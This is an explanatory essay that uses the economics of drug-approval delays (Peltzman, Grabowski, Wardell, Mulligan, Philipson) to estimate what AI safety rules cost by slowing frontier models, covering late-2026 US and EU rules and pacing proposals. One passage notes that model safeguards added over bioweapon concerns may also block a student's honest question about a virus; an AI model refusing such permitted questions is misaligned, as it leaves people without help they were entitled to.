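# Estimating what safety rules cost by delaying AI, using the economics of drug approval

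## What does it mean to say that safety rules cost something by slowing AI?

To prevent harm, a safety rule for artificial intelligence (AI) may require a developer to test a model, show it to a government, fit it with safeguards, or wait before using or selling it. The rule's safety tax is everything people give up because of it, whether money, computing power, model performance or time. The delay cost is the part of that tax that comes from benefits arriving later than they would have without the rule. If a model could help a hospital read scans from March and a rule moves the date to May, the delay cost is two months of better-read scans. Avoiding any harm the model would have done in those two months counts as a benefit of the rule.

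Most of the argument is about frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later, but he also asks the industry to slow down.

### The rules and proposals of late 2026

In the United States, the central text is an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on their cyber capabilities, and the order disclaims any licensing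 requirement. A rejected May draft allowed 90 days of access, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump had also postponed a signing ceremony over concerns that a similar policy could reduce America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

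Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes legislation that includes a speed limit on AI improving itself. Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a model with significantly greater capabilities to help make future frontier models more capable. Lifland (2026) quotes the passage in full in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. As worded, the limit restricts how developers use the model in their own research but not whether they sell it to customers.

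Eli Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown. Its word for the policy is pacing, which here means deliberately slowing the development of frontier models to leave time for safety work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, offer the US government four options:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models;
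- minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for serving outside customers and 25% for safety work done in the open;
- a rule that companies may use only older models for AI research, perhaps ones that finished training at least nine months before;
- a ceiling on risk, such as less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, with outside assessors as judges.

In the European Union, the safety rules themselves have been delayed. The EU's AI Act places special duties on "high-risk" systems, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts job applications and software that scores borrowers as examples. The National Law Review reports that the duties for stand-alone systems like these now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI inside products that already fall under safety law, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. Developers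 can put off the expense, but a job applicant whom such software wrongly screens out must wait 16 months longer for the protection.

### Where the cost comes from

Part of the safety tax is the work of writing documentation, running tests and answering auditors, which staff must do even when the rules don't delay the product. How much this costs depends partly on how well the authorities do their own job. The recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the AI Act's duties, describe a compliance burden "heavier than expected" and attribute it to late technical standards and late national authorities. The standards are supposed to tell companies what they must do to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The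 first harmonised standard came out in October 2026.

A rule can also move computing power from one use to another. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes an imaginary company that shifts its computing power in order to slow down. The share used to make models more capable falls from 64% to 19%, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51% and the share for research that does not add capabilities rises from 4% to 11%. Most of the computing power taken from capabilities research therefore goes to people using today's models, who get faster or cheaper service. Future users wait longer for better models, but an estimate that counts only that wait leaves out the gain to current users.

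Other models arrive on time but do less. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Such safeguards may also block a student's honest question about a virus. At the extreme, users lose a model they already had, as Anthropic's customers did with two models in June 2026.

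The most familiar case is a later release, where a finished model sits unused while somebody examines it. Much of the loss falls on people outside the AI industry. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warn in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the 30-day window could hold up businesses that depend on frontier models but don't build them.

Finally, a rule that keeps an AI model out of research may also delay later models, because models now help to build their successors. The total delay can therefore be much longer or shorter than the wait the rule requires. Lifland projects that a 60 to 90 day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic has also postponed the main training run of its next model by six weeks, while its research continues. In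 the same modelling, this delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. All these figures are medians of wide distributions from a simulation, and nobody has yet been able to check them against events. The waiting-period figures also assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

### The economic terms

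How much a rule delays AI depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the rule. If a company already planned to spend a month testing its model before release, and the government runs its own tests in the same month, the executive order delays nothing. If the company would have released the model at once, the order delays it by up to 30 days. Someone who takes the rejected May draft as the baseline could call the same order a speed-up of up to 60 days. Much of the disagreement over delay costs is about which baseline to use.

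Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative that people give up. When an engineer spends a month preparing for an audit, the opportunity cost is the value of the improvement that engineer would otherwise have made. Estimates of what a rule costs can easily count the same loss twice. If a developer moves chips to safety research and its next model comes out later as a result, the delay accounts for most of the chips' opportunity cost. Adding the price of the chips to the full value of the lost months would therefore double count much of the loss.

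Consumer surplus is the most users would pay for something, minus what they actually pay. A translator who would pay up to $60 a month for a new model that costs $20 has a surplus of $40 a month, so a month's delay would seem to cost her $40.

The delay doesn't cost her the new model's full $40 surplus, because she already has last year's model. If that one also costs $20 and she would pay up to $50 for it, it gives her a surplus of $30, so the delay costs her $10. Economists call what a new product adds over the best available substitute its marginal value. For someone with no usable substitute, such as a patient with an untreatable disease, the marginal value is the product's full value.

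The discount rate is the yearly rate at which later benefits and costs count for less than earlier ones. The choice of rate matters more over longer periods. In *A Re-examination of the Costs of Medical R&D*, Philipson, Sun and colleagues calculate the cost of nearly twelve years of drug research and approval, valued at the start. The same spending comes to $328 million at a rate of 3% and $218 million at 11%.

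Economists use the value of a statistical life to combine deaths and dollars in one total. This is the amount a population would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own chance of dying by one in 100,000, the value is $10 million. It measures how people trade money against small risks, not what a particular person's life is worth.

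The last two terms describe mistakes a regulator can make. A false approval lets through a product that does net harm, and a false rejection blocks or delays one that does net good. Imagine a model that is good at finding flaws in banking software. Clearing it is a false approval if thieves use it to do more damage than its honest users prevent. Holding it back is a false rejection if banks' own engineers would have used it to fix the flaws in time, with little misuse elsewhere. Governments face a similar problem when they decide whether to have a rule at all. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

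### Why people reach for drug approval

Medicines are the longest-studied case of products that need a regulator's approval before they can be sold. Since the 1970s, economists have argued about the drug lag, which is how much later a medicine reaches patients in one country than in another, or than it would under looser rules. Approvals have dates, and disease registries record how long patients live, so researchers can compare survival before and after a drug arrives. AI has no comparably clear records. People on opposite sides of the debate over AI rules still draw on the comparison with medicines. Some want an "FDA for AI", modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, while others see that agency's history as a warning about the harm caution can do. The June executive order is looser than what either group has in mind, since it asks for access and requires no approval.

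### Revenue, share prices and welfare

News coverage of a delay often reports what it cost a company, which differs from what it cost society. If the new model is late and the translator stays on the same company's old one, the company loses no revenue, but she loses $10 of surplus. If she would have switched from a rival, the company loses $20 of revenue, the rival keeps that $20, and she still loses $10. Revenue also overstates what a company loses, because serving customers costs money. Philipson and colleagues assume that a drug maker's profit, after production costs, is 80% of what patients spend. An AI company may well keep less, because it pays for chips and electricity with every answer.

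A company's share price is an even less direct measure of society's loss. It reflects the profits that investors expect from that company, and a rule can raise those profits by holding back competitors or lower them by sending customers elsewhere. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced its six-week postponement along with a voluntary 14-day version of the waiting period. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading. One morning's trading is weak evidence of anything, and neither a rise nor a fall of 8% would measure how much society gained or lost from the delay.

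Delay-cost estimates measure the welfare that society loses. Philipson and colleagues define the social value of a drug as consumer surplus plus profits, minus the cost of developing it, all discounted to one date. The cost of a delay is the change in that total when the drug enters the market later. They estimate that if the combination therapy that transformed HIV treatment had arrived a year sooner, patients would have gained $19 billion in surplus and manufacturers $4 billion in profit, while research costs would have fallen by at most $33 million. In their accounting, an extra year in the approval queue adds nothing to research costs, because the company has already spent that money.

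The ratio of welfare to profits varies between drugs, so welfare cannot be estimated from profits alone. The team estimates that if the breast cancer drug Herceptin had entered the market a year earlier, patients would have gained $8 billion and producers $1 billion. For Rituxan, a lymphoma drug, the figures are $310 million and $330 million. In their formula, a delay can also raise welfare by keeping a harmful drug from patients, but the estimates assume that all three drugs do more good than harm. The $19 billion is therefore the cost of delaying a treatment that is now known to work, which a regulator would not yet know during the review.

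## How did economists measure the drug lag?

Unlike Philipson and colleagues, who could name the drugs whose delay they were valuing, the economists who first tried to measure the cost of American drug rules, in the early 1970s, had no list of the drugs affected. They could see that fewer new medicines were reaching the market, but they had to work out how many more there would have been without the rules, and whether those medicines would have been useful.

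### The 1962 amendments

A 1938 law required American drug companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. The drug could go on sale after sixty days unless the agency objected. Then the sedative thalidomide caused many birth defects, mostly abroad. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept it off the American market, though Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), reports that about 20,000 Americans took it as an "experimental" drug. Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris amendments. Companies now had to prove that a drug was both safe and effective, using "adequate and well-controlled investigations". The amendments also gave the FDA control over tests on people and over advertising claims, and ended automatic approval after sixty days.

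Applications for new drugs grew much longer, and fewer new drugs reached the market. The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages for a new drug in 1958 and about 72,000 pages, in 167 volumes, for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), count 233 new chemical entities (compounds never sold before) in the United States between 1957 and 1961, 93 in the next five years and 76 in the five after that. Congress wanted some of this fall, because the law was meant to keep out drugs that don't work.

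### Peltzman's forecast

The best-known attempt to put a cost on the rest is Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Peltzman assumed that companies bring out more drugs, after a lag, when the market for drugs grows. He measured the market by indicators such as spending on doctors' services and the number of prescriptions filled outside hospitals. He fitted the relationship to data from 1948 to 1962 and used it to predict how many new drugs would have appeared after 1962 without the amendments. According to Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* (2021), the prediction was 41 new drugs a year and the actual number was 16. Peltzman attributed the whole gap of 25 a year to the amendments.

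That last step is the weak one because the forecast uses only demand. Anything that made drugs harder to discover, or made companies less willing to sell them, is therefore counted as an effect of regulation. Grabowski and colleagues consider several such factors. Researchers may have used up the easier discoveries in the 1950s. Safety testing had become more sophisticated and more expensive, and companies might have done much of it anyway to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and manufacturers. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate subcommittee that new drugs would have become rarer even if the FDA had done nothing.

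The timing also makes it harder to blame the amendments for the slowdown. Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, notes that the slowdown began some months before the amendments took effect, and that other countries had a similar one. Peltzman knew about the early start, but argued that the old relationship between demand and new drugs had changed with the amendments, which a decline already under way wouldn't explain. But the thalidomide scare came at almost the same time, so either could explain a break in the early 1960s.

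Another economist, Martin Baily, had already tried to separate the effect of regulation from the effect of good ideas running out. He related the number of new drugs to what companies had spent on research about five years earlier, and used the number of drugs introduced over the preceding years as a stand-in for how many opportunities had been used up. In data up to 1969, he found that both factors mattered, and that regulation alone multiplied the research cost of a new drug by 3.8. When Grabowski and colleagues added five more years of data, Baily's measure of exhaustion stopped being statistically significant in every version they tried. Ideas may still have been running out, but Baily's stand-in was a poor way to tell.

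### Were the missing drugs any good?

If the amendments had only removed useless drugs, the gap of 25 a year would be a benefit. Peltzman tested this with demand curves, which show how much of a product people would buy at each price. If companies had been fooling doctors with exaggerated claims, doctors would have prescribed a new drug heavily at first and cut back once they saw the results. Peltzman used prices and market shares to estimate demand for new drugs soon after launch and again four years later, and found little difference. He concluded that the pre-1962 market had wasted little on ineffective drugs. By Seidman's account, he valued the benefit of stopping that waste at about $100 million a year.

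This test only works if doctors find out when a drug does nothing. Seidman argues that doctors generally learn little from experience unless they run large controlled experiments. People could keep buying a useless pill for years if it treats an illness that goes away by itself. Peltzman's second check is more convincing on this point, because it used expert ratings from hospitals, state drug panels and the American Medical Association. Grabowski, in *Drug Regulation and Innovation* (1976), reports Peltzman's conclusion that at most about 10% of new drugs were ineffective before 1962, and roughly the same proportion afterwards.

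Peltzman decided that early demand was a fair guide to what drugs were worth, so he could value the missing ones without knowing what they were. Suppose that nobody would pay more than $15 for a prescription of a new drug, that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, and that people buy 10 million prescriptions at $5. The consumer surplus is the area between the demand curve and the price, which is half of $10 times 10 million, or $50 million. If a shortage of new drugs halves the number sold at every price, the surplus drops to $25 million, so the shortage costs consumers $25 million. In principle, the demand curve reflects only the value that new drugs add beyond existing ones.

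Using the real data, Peltzman found that demand for new drugs was lower after 1962. He estimated that having fewer new drugs, and doctors getting less information about them, cost $300 to $400 million a year. Weaker competition, which raised the prices of existing drugs, cost about $50 million more. Subtracting the $100 million benefit leaves a net loss of $250 to $350 million a year, which Peltzman compared to a 5 to 10% tax on all consumer spending on drugs. The total excludes injuries from unsafe drugs, which he considered separately.

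Reason's *Trends* (1973) describes how the economist Milton Friedman took up the result in a Newsweek column and suggested that perhaps the FDA should be abolished. In the same year, Senator Gaylord Nelson held hearings that his staff saw as a chance to refute such criticism. Nelson asked Peltzman whether market demand determines a drug's scientific value. Peltzman said it does not, but that if a drug has scientific merit, "somebody ought to be buying it". Nelson replied by citing a drug that doctors prescribed often but that most experts thought they should hardly use at all. Gieringer makes the same objection, noting that worthless patent medicines used to sell extremely well.

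The FDA argued that the missing drugs were minor and that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. But the agency kept changing its mind about which drugs were important. Grabowski sets out four official assessments, made between 1971 and 1974. Of the drugs introduced in 1959, 21 were rated important in the first assessment and only 4 in the last. Whether the number of important drugs fell therefore depends on which list is used. On the 1971 list, the average drops from 14.5 a year in 1955–62 to about 9 a year in 1963–70, but on the 1974 list it barely changes, from 4.4 to 4.3.

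Sales can be measured without relying on anyone's list. If only minor drugs had disappeared, the remaining new drugs should have sold more on average. But in Peltzman's data, new drugs averaged about 0.1% of prescriptions each both before and after 1962, so their combined market share fell roughly in line with their number. This is evidence against the FDA's claim, but it isn't conclusive. A drug that saves people with a rare disease has a tiny market share, so sales reveal little about whether drugs of that kind were lost.

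### Comparing America with Britain

At the hearings, Nelson demanded that Peltzman name "just one significant drug entity" that patients could get in Britain but not in the United States. Peltzman mentioned two heart drugs but wouldn't debate their pharmacology. He said he wasn't a pharmacologist, and that his analysis depended as much on drugs nobody had developed as on drugs sold only abroad.

The pharmacologist William Wardell listed the drugs introduced between 1962 and 1971 and sorted them by whether they were available only in the United States, only in Britain, or in both. The United States was well behind. Wardell then reviewed the medical evidence on most of these drugs and surveyed doctors. British doctors used many of the drugs missing from America and considered them important. Doctors at a leading American teaching hospital had often not heard of them, but generally wanted the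 ones they knew about. Wardell also looked at side effects and concluded that Britain's earlier access had done little harm compared with that from older drugs.

The FDA found this much harder to dismiss than a demand curve. In 1973 the agency had told Nelson's subcommittee that Americans weren't missing any significant drug "known to be safe and effective". Seidman observes that this is close to a tautology, because the FDA itself decided which drugs were known to be safe and effective. The two heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol, suited some patients with asthma or heart failure who couldn't take the one American alternative. In 1974 the director of the FDA's drugs bureau, Richard Crout, retracted the earlier statement and agreed that some drugs sold abroad were potential gains. But doctors discovered further side effects of the two heart drugs after Britain had started using them, so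 going without a drug could look like a clear loss to Americans one year and look different a few years later.

Wardell's comparison measures the difference between a stricter system and a looser one rather than the full effect of having rules, because Britain also regulated drugs. Britain introduced safety reviews before marketing in 1963, after thalidomide, and required proof of efficacy from 1971.

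Grabowski and colleagues instead used Britain as a control. If researchers everywhere were running out of ideas, or if thalidomide had made everyone more cautious, British companies should have seen a decline too. Any extra decline in America would then be due to American rules. Economists now call this approach difference-in-differences, because it compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in an unaffected one.

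For each country, the team counted only the drugs discovered and introduced there, then divided that number by what the country's drug industry had spent on research about five years earlier. They did this to limit what they called an "echo". American companies sold many of the drugs used in Britain, so an American rule that discouraged research would also reduce British introductions, and comparing simple counts of new drugs would hide part of the rule's effect.

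| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 23.2 | 40.8 |
| 1962–66 | 5.4 | 23.2 |
| 1966–70 | 3.9 | 14.4 |
| 1970–74 | 2.9 | 6.1 |

*New drugs per $100 million of research spending, in 1963 dollars, calculated from Grabowski and colleagues.*

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, research productivity fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. Dividing six by three removes the decline that both countries shared, and suggests that American rules roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. The last row also suggests that efficacy rules lower productivity, since British productivity fell faster than American productivity once Britain had its own efficacy rule.

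The team then did the same thing more carefully with a regression on American data from 1954 to 1974:

log(N/E) = −0.49 − 0.85 D − 0.10 T₁ − 0.15 T₂

Here N is the number of new drugs and E the earlier research spending. D is 0 through 1961 and 1 afterwards, so it captures the effect of the amendments. T₁ counts the years up to 1960 and T₂ the years after that. The team set the 0.15 to match the rate at which British productivity was falling, about 15% a year, rather than estimating it from American data. The American data would have given a decline of about 9% a year, and more of the fall in productivity would then have been attributed to regulation. Even with the British rate, the amendments lowered log productivity by 0.85, multiplying the cost of a new drug by 2.3. Other versions of the model gave multiples as low as 1.8. On these estimates, regulation explains more than a third of the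 total rise in costs over the decade.

The team argue that their figures are, if anything, too low, because they treat the entire British decline as unrelated to regulation, when some of it probably came from Britain's 1963 rules and from the American law's effects in Britain. That reasoning is sound, but the method also depends on the two countries having moved in parallel before the American law changed. The British figures start only in 1960, which is too late to check this.

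Their result implies a somewhat smaller effect than Peltzman estimated, but still a large one. If the amendments multiplied the cost of a new drug by 1.8 to 2.3, and research spending stayed the same, companies would have introduced roughly 29 to 37 new drugs a year without the amendments, instead of 16. Peltzman's figure was 41. The calculation is crude, and it leaves out any research that companies abandoned because it was no longer profitable. Gieringer also cites work by Steven Wiggins, who used only data from the 1970s and found that regulation reduced new drug introductions by 60%, about the same proportion as Peltzman found.

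### Mulligan's two test cases

Peltzman never knew what his 25 missing drugs a year would have treated. Mulligan has less to guess because he looks for recent cases where the product is known, rather than rerunning the old forecast.

Generic drugs copy medicines that patients have already used for years, so keeping them off the market does little to protect anyone from ineffective treatments. After the FDA began prioritizing competition in 2017, approvals of generics rose from 54 to 73 a month. Retail drug prices, which had risen 3.7% relative to other prices in the previous two years, fell 1.5% in the next two. Cheaper generics also make inventing drugs less profitable, so Mulligan subtracts an estimate of lost innovation. He still finds a net gain between 2012 and 2020, worth about 1% of what a drug earns before its patent expires. By comparison, Peltzman estimated a loss of about 8% of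 industry revenue. Mulligan's subtraction assumes that patents already last about as long as they should. If they are too short, the gain would be smaller.

The other case is the Covid vaccines, where he calculates what a six-month delay would cost the United States. He assumes the six months rather than measuring how long the FDA took. In the simplest version, he multiplies half a year by 500,000 deaths a year, by the 90% of them that a vaccine would prevent, and by $2.1 million per death, which comes to $0.47 trillion. The value per death is much lower than the usual $10 million or so because the people who died of Covid were mostly old or ill and had, on average, about a fifth as many healthy years left as the general population.

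A second version also counts what people give up to avoid infection while they wait. Mulligan assumes that the vaccine's arrival would raise private production by 3 to 10% and reduce deaths by one third to two thirds. A six-month delay then costs between $0.68 trillion and $2.05 trillion. Most of that range comes from the production assumption, for which he offers several plausible values instead of an estimate.

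Mulligan also points out something that Peltzman's accounting misses, which is that people who can't get an approved product turn to substitutes. During the pandemic, schools closed and patients skipped medical appointments, though no regulator had tested whether those measures were safe or effective. A rule that keeps out a doubtful medicine may therefore push people towards something worse. But an effective vaccine during a pandemic is close to the most valuable product a regulator could ever delay. Mulligan's estimate shows how large the cost of delay can get in a rare case, and it can't be applied to the average drug.

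### Do slow reviews put companies off?

FDA reviews have become much faster since Peltzman wrote. The median review took 26.6 months before a 1992 law let the agency charge companies fees, and 9.9 months between 2012 and 2022, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*. European reviews are now slower than American ones, at least for rare diseases. *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* reports median review times of 353 days in Europe and 244 days in the United States for drugs the FDA approved between 2020 and 2023.

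Even a fairly short review may matter if companies plan around it. *Regulatory Review Time and Pharmaceutical R&D* (Chorniy, Bailey and colleagues, 2019) tested whether they do. It used the 171 drugs that the FDA approved between 1999 and 2005 to calculate how long the agency had spent reviewing drugs for each type of disease, then counted how many drugs companies had in development for each type in 2006. The data covered 216 disease categories, with an average review of 466 days and an average of 9.6 drugs in development per category. Comparing many diseases at one time avoids Peltzman's problem, which was that other things changed around the same time as the single law he studied.

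Companies were developing fewer drugs in categories where past reviews had been longer. Near the average review time, each extra 78 days was associated with one fewer drug in development. Chorniy and colleagues also say that doubling the review time is associated with about six fewer drugs, but this overstates their result. Their main coefficient of −6.39 applies to the natural logarithm of review time, so a doubling implies about 4.4 fewer drugs.

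Some other factor might cause both slow reviews and low research activity. For instance, a disease that scientists understand poorly might attract little research and also take the FDA longer to assess. To address this, the team control for deaths and illness, drug prices, and the length of the FDA's review documents, as a measure of complexity. The result holds with these controls, but they acknowledge that they have limited ability to rule out such causes. For example, the FDA's cancer division was among its fastest, and several cancers were among the most crowded fields of research. Fast reviews may have attracted the companies, or companies and the FDA may both have been prioritizing cancer.

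Another reason not to add up these effects across diseases is that companies may respond to a slow review by moving to a disease with a faster one. The slow category then loses a drug and the fast one gains it, with no fall in the total. John Vernon and co-authors had earlier studied total research spending at seven companies and found a much weaker response, with a 10% cut in approval times raising spending by 0.9 to 1.7%. But they had only nine yearly observations, so their study isn't a firm basis for a lower figure either. Most drugs in development also never reach the market; in the 1970s, fewer than one in ten compounds that entered clinical trials did.

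### Late drugs and missing drugs

A rule can delay a drug or stop it from arriving at all, and the second loss is much larger. Suppose a drug would help 10,000 patients a year for 15 years, until something better replaced it. If it arrives two years late, 20,000 patients miss out. If the company drops it because approval would cost too much, 150,000 patients miss out, minus any who could be treated with something else.

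Wardell's method works well for finding late drugs, because they are already on sale in another country, but it can't find drugs that no company developed. The American market was so large that a rule there could also keep a drug from reaching British patients, and the two countries would then look equally well supplied.

Peltzman's yearly counts combine the loss from drugs that arrived late with the loss from drugs that never arrived. While delays are getting longer, fewer drugs arrive each year even if companies abandon none of them, but the flow should recover once the delays stop growing. On the estimates that Grabowski and colleagues use, the time from first research spending to launch doubled from four years in 1962 to eight in 1970 and then levelled off. Lengthening delays could therefore account for a good part of the fall during the 1960s. But Gieringer reports that approvals stayed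 at around 17 a year after 1970, when they should have picked up again. So at least some drugs never arrived, whether because of the rules or because of the other causes that had reduced research productivity in Britain too.

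## How is a period of delay turned into money and lives?

How much patients lose when a drug arrives late depends mostly on what happens at the end of the drug's life, perhaps decades later.

### The formula and its two cases

Take a product that would give people benefits worth b(t) dollars a year, t years after its launch. At a discount rate r, a benefit t years away counts for e^(−rt) of its face value, where e is about 2.718. Adding up the whole stream gives its present value:

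PV = ∫ b(t) e^(−rt) dt

Now a rule delays the launch by d years, and everything afterwards happens just as it would have, only d years later. Each benefit moves from year t to year t + d, so each one shrinks by the same factor, e^(−rd). The late stream is worth e^(−rd) × PV, and the delay has cost

loss = (1 − e^(−rd)) × PV

For a short delay, the loss is approximately r × d × PV, where r is the annual discount rate, d is the delay in years, and PV is the present value of the product. At a rate of 3%, a one-year delay costs about 3% of that value.

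That formula assumes the product's last day moves back along with its first. Often it doesn't, because something better will replace the product on a date that has nothing to do with when it launched. People then lose the benefits of the first d years and get nothing back at the end:

loss = ∫ b(t) e^(−rt) dt, taken from 0 to d

A product worth $1 billion a year for 20 years has a present value of $15.0 billion at a 3% discount rate. If it arrives a year late and its end date is fixed, people lose the first year, worth about $0.99 billion. If the end date also moves a year later, they gain a twenty-first year, worth $0.54 billion today, which reduces the loss to about $0.44 billion.

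| | Whole stream shifts | End date fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No substitute, 3% rate | 0.44 | 0.99 |
| No substitute, 11% rate | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Substitute gives half the benefit, 3% rate | 0.22 | 0.49 |

*Cost of a one-year delay, in billions of dollars, for a product worth $1 billion a year for 20 years.*

The discount rate moves the two answers in opposite directions. At a rate of zero, shifting the stream costs nothing, since people still get 20 years of the product. That result is somewhat suspect when the product is a medicine, because the patients who benefit in the twenty-first year are not the ones who died in the first, and the formula offsets one group's loss with the other's gain.

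The substitute matters as much as the end date. If people already have something that gives them half the benefit, every figure halves. If that substitute only becomes available six months into the delay, the fixed-end loss is about $0.74 billion, because people get no benefit for the first six months and half the benefit for the next six.

Which case applies depends on whether the delay also postpones the end of the product's use. A drug that a rival's better drug will displace in 2040 has a fixed end, and so, more or less, does an AI model that a stronger one will replace within months. If the same rule also delays the replacement, the whole stream shifts later. For a product that people will use forever, both formulas give $0.99 billion, because the extra year at the end is too far off to be worth anything today. Deaths in an epidemic are a clear fixed-end case, and Mulligan counted the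 deaths from a six-month vaccine delay that way.

Because real products spread slowly, it matters which year of use a delay removes, as it wouldn't if the benefit were the same every year. Suppose doctors take five years to get used to a new drug whenever it launches, and the drug's use ends on a fixed date. Launching a year late then removes a year of full use, not the first year, when use is low. An estimate based on first-year sales would therefore be much too low.

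### Three drugs that worked

Philipson and colleagues used the fixed-end approach to estimate that having HIV combination therapy a year sooner was worth $19 billion. In their model, a year's delay hurts only people who fall ill before the drug arrives, because everyone diagnosed later gets it either way.

The team first estimates how much each drug improved survival. They use cancer registries, which record how long patients lived after diagnosis, and similar data on HIV from earlier work on AIDS. They compare survival in years when a drug was available with survival in years when it wasn't, after removing the general upward trend. They can then draw a survival curve for a drug that arrives in its actual year, or up to three years earlier or later. Because there is no untreated control group, the estimated benefit of a drug may include the effect of other improvements in care around the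 same time.

The team next puts a dollar value on the extra survival. They use a utility function, a formula for how well off a person is given their income and chances of survival, rather than multiplying the number of deaths by the value of a statistical life. They then solve for the yearly payment at which a patient who pays for the drug is exactly as well off as one who goes without it. They set income at $69,200, twice American output per person in 2000, to account for the value of leisure. Finally, they subtract the cost of treatment, which is $15,000 a year for HIV.

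On these assumptions, someone diagnosed with AIDS in 1990 would have paid $18,395 to get the therapy a year earlier. The extra treatment would have cost $5,806, leaving a surplus of $12,589. About 40,000 people were diagnosed that year, so as a group they lost roughly $0.5 billion. Repeating this for every group diagnosed from 1984 to 1996 and adding the results gives the $19 billion.

However, almost two thirds of the total comes from people diagnosed between 1984 and 1986, few of whom lived to see the therapy, as the team's own spending figures show. A patient diagnosed in 1984 could expect to spend $731 on the therapy, which after discounting buys less than a month of it. Yet in the model, the same patient would pay $138,234 for the therapy to arrive when it did. For patients diagnosed in 1996, the year's head start is worth $14,675 and costs $14,413, so they gain almost nothing.

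This looks backwards, because the later patients were the ones still alive to be treated. A likely cause is that the survival comparison applies the same absolute effect to every group, including groups with hardly anyone left to save. The therapy clearly did a great deal of good, but the $19 billion figure is a poor guide to the true cost of a year's delay, which could be higher or lower.

Delaying any of the drugs except the lymphoma drug loses patients more in dollars than it loses companies, but companies lose a larger share of their potential gains. Bringing the HIV therapy to market a year earlier raises company profits from it by 9.1% and patients' surplus by 5.2%. In the published version, Philipson, Sun and Goldman (2012) conclude that patients would benefit most from faster drug development.

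These results don't describe a typical drug. In *Cost of Caution*, an earlier version of the study, Sun and Philipson (2010) call the three treatments "particular success stories" and say they chose them to show what delay can cost. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, published that version and helped fund the research. On the other hand, the study counts only longer lives, so it understates the drugs' benefits if they also made those lives more comfortable.

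### Faster reviews under user fees

An estimate of the average effect of delay has to include the drugs that turned out badly. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) includes them by evaluating a whole policy, the 1992 law under which drug companies pay the FDA fees and the agency commits to review deadlines in return. The paper combines data on drug sales, review times and safety withdrawals to estimate what the faster reviews were worth.

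Producers gained $7 to $11 billion and consumers $7 to $20 billion, for a total of $14 to $31 billion. The consumer range is wide because sales data don't include the most people would have paid, so the team had to assume how much of a drug's value its maker could capture while the patent lasted.

They also express the gain as 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. This is the gain of $14 billion to $31 billion converted at $100,000 per life-year, not a count of years that patients actually lived.

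The team estimated the harm differently. They looked at drugs submitted under the first two user-fee laws and later withdrawn for safety reasons, and estimated that these drugs caused the loss of at most about 56,000 life-years. They call this an "extreme upper bound" because they attributed every withdrawal to the faster reviews and assumed that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody. Both assumptions raise the estimate, but it is an upper bound only if the team knew about nearly all the injuries, and patients and doctors don't report every injury to the FDA.

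The comparison also depends on valuing a life-year at $100,000. At $300,000, the gains shrink to between 47,000 and 103,000 life-years, while the upper estimate of the harm stays at 56,000. The lower estimate of the gains would then be smaller than that harm.

### Where $10 trillion comes from

The largest figures for drug delay come from *The Multi-Trillion Dollar Opportunity in Reforming the FDA*, a 2026 report by Tomas Philipson. He co-wrote the user-fee study and the study of the three drugs, and was acting chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers. Unleash Prosperity Now, the advocacy affiliate of the free-market group Unleash Prosperity, published the report, according to the group's *Trump Can Win the Race To Cure Deadly Diseases* (2026).

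Philipson (2026), in *The FDA's New Leaders Can Unleash Innovation*, explains the main calculation with a toothbrush. If you would pay $100 to brush your teeth for a year and a toothbrush costs $5, its value is 20 times its price. (Strictly, the gain above the price is $95, or 19 times the price.) For medical products, he puts the multiple at around 15. American net sales of drugs, biologics and devices were about $676 billion in 2024, so a year of benefits comes to about $10.1 trillion. This applies the fixed-end formula to the whole market at once, treating a one-year delay as the loss of one full year of benefits.

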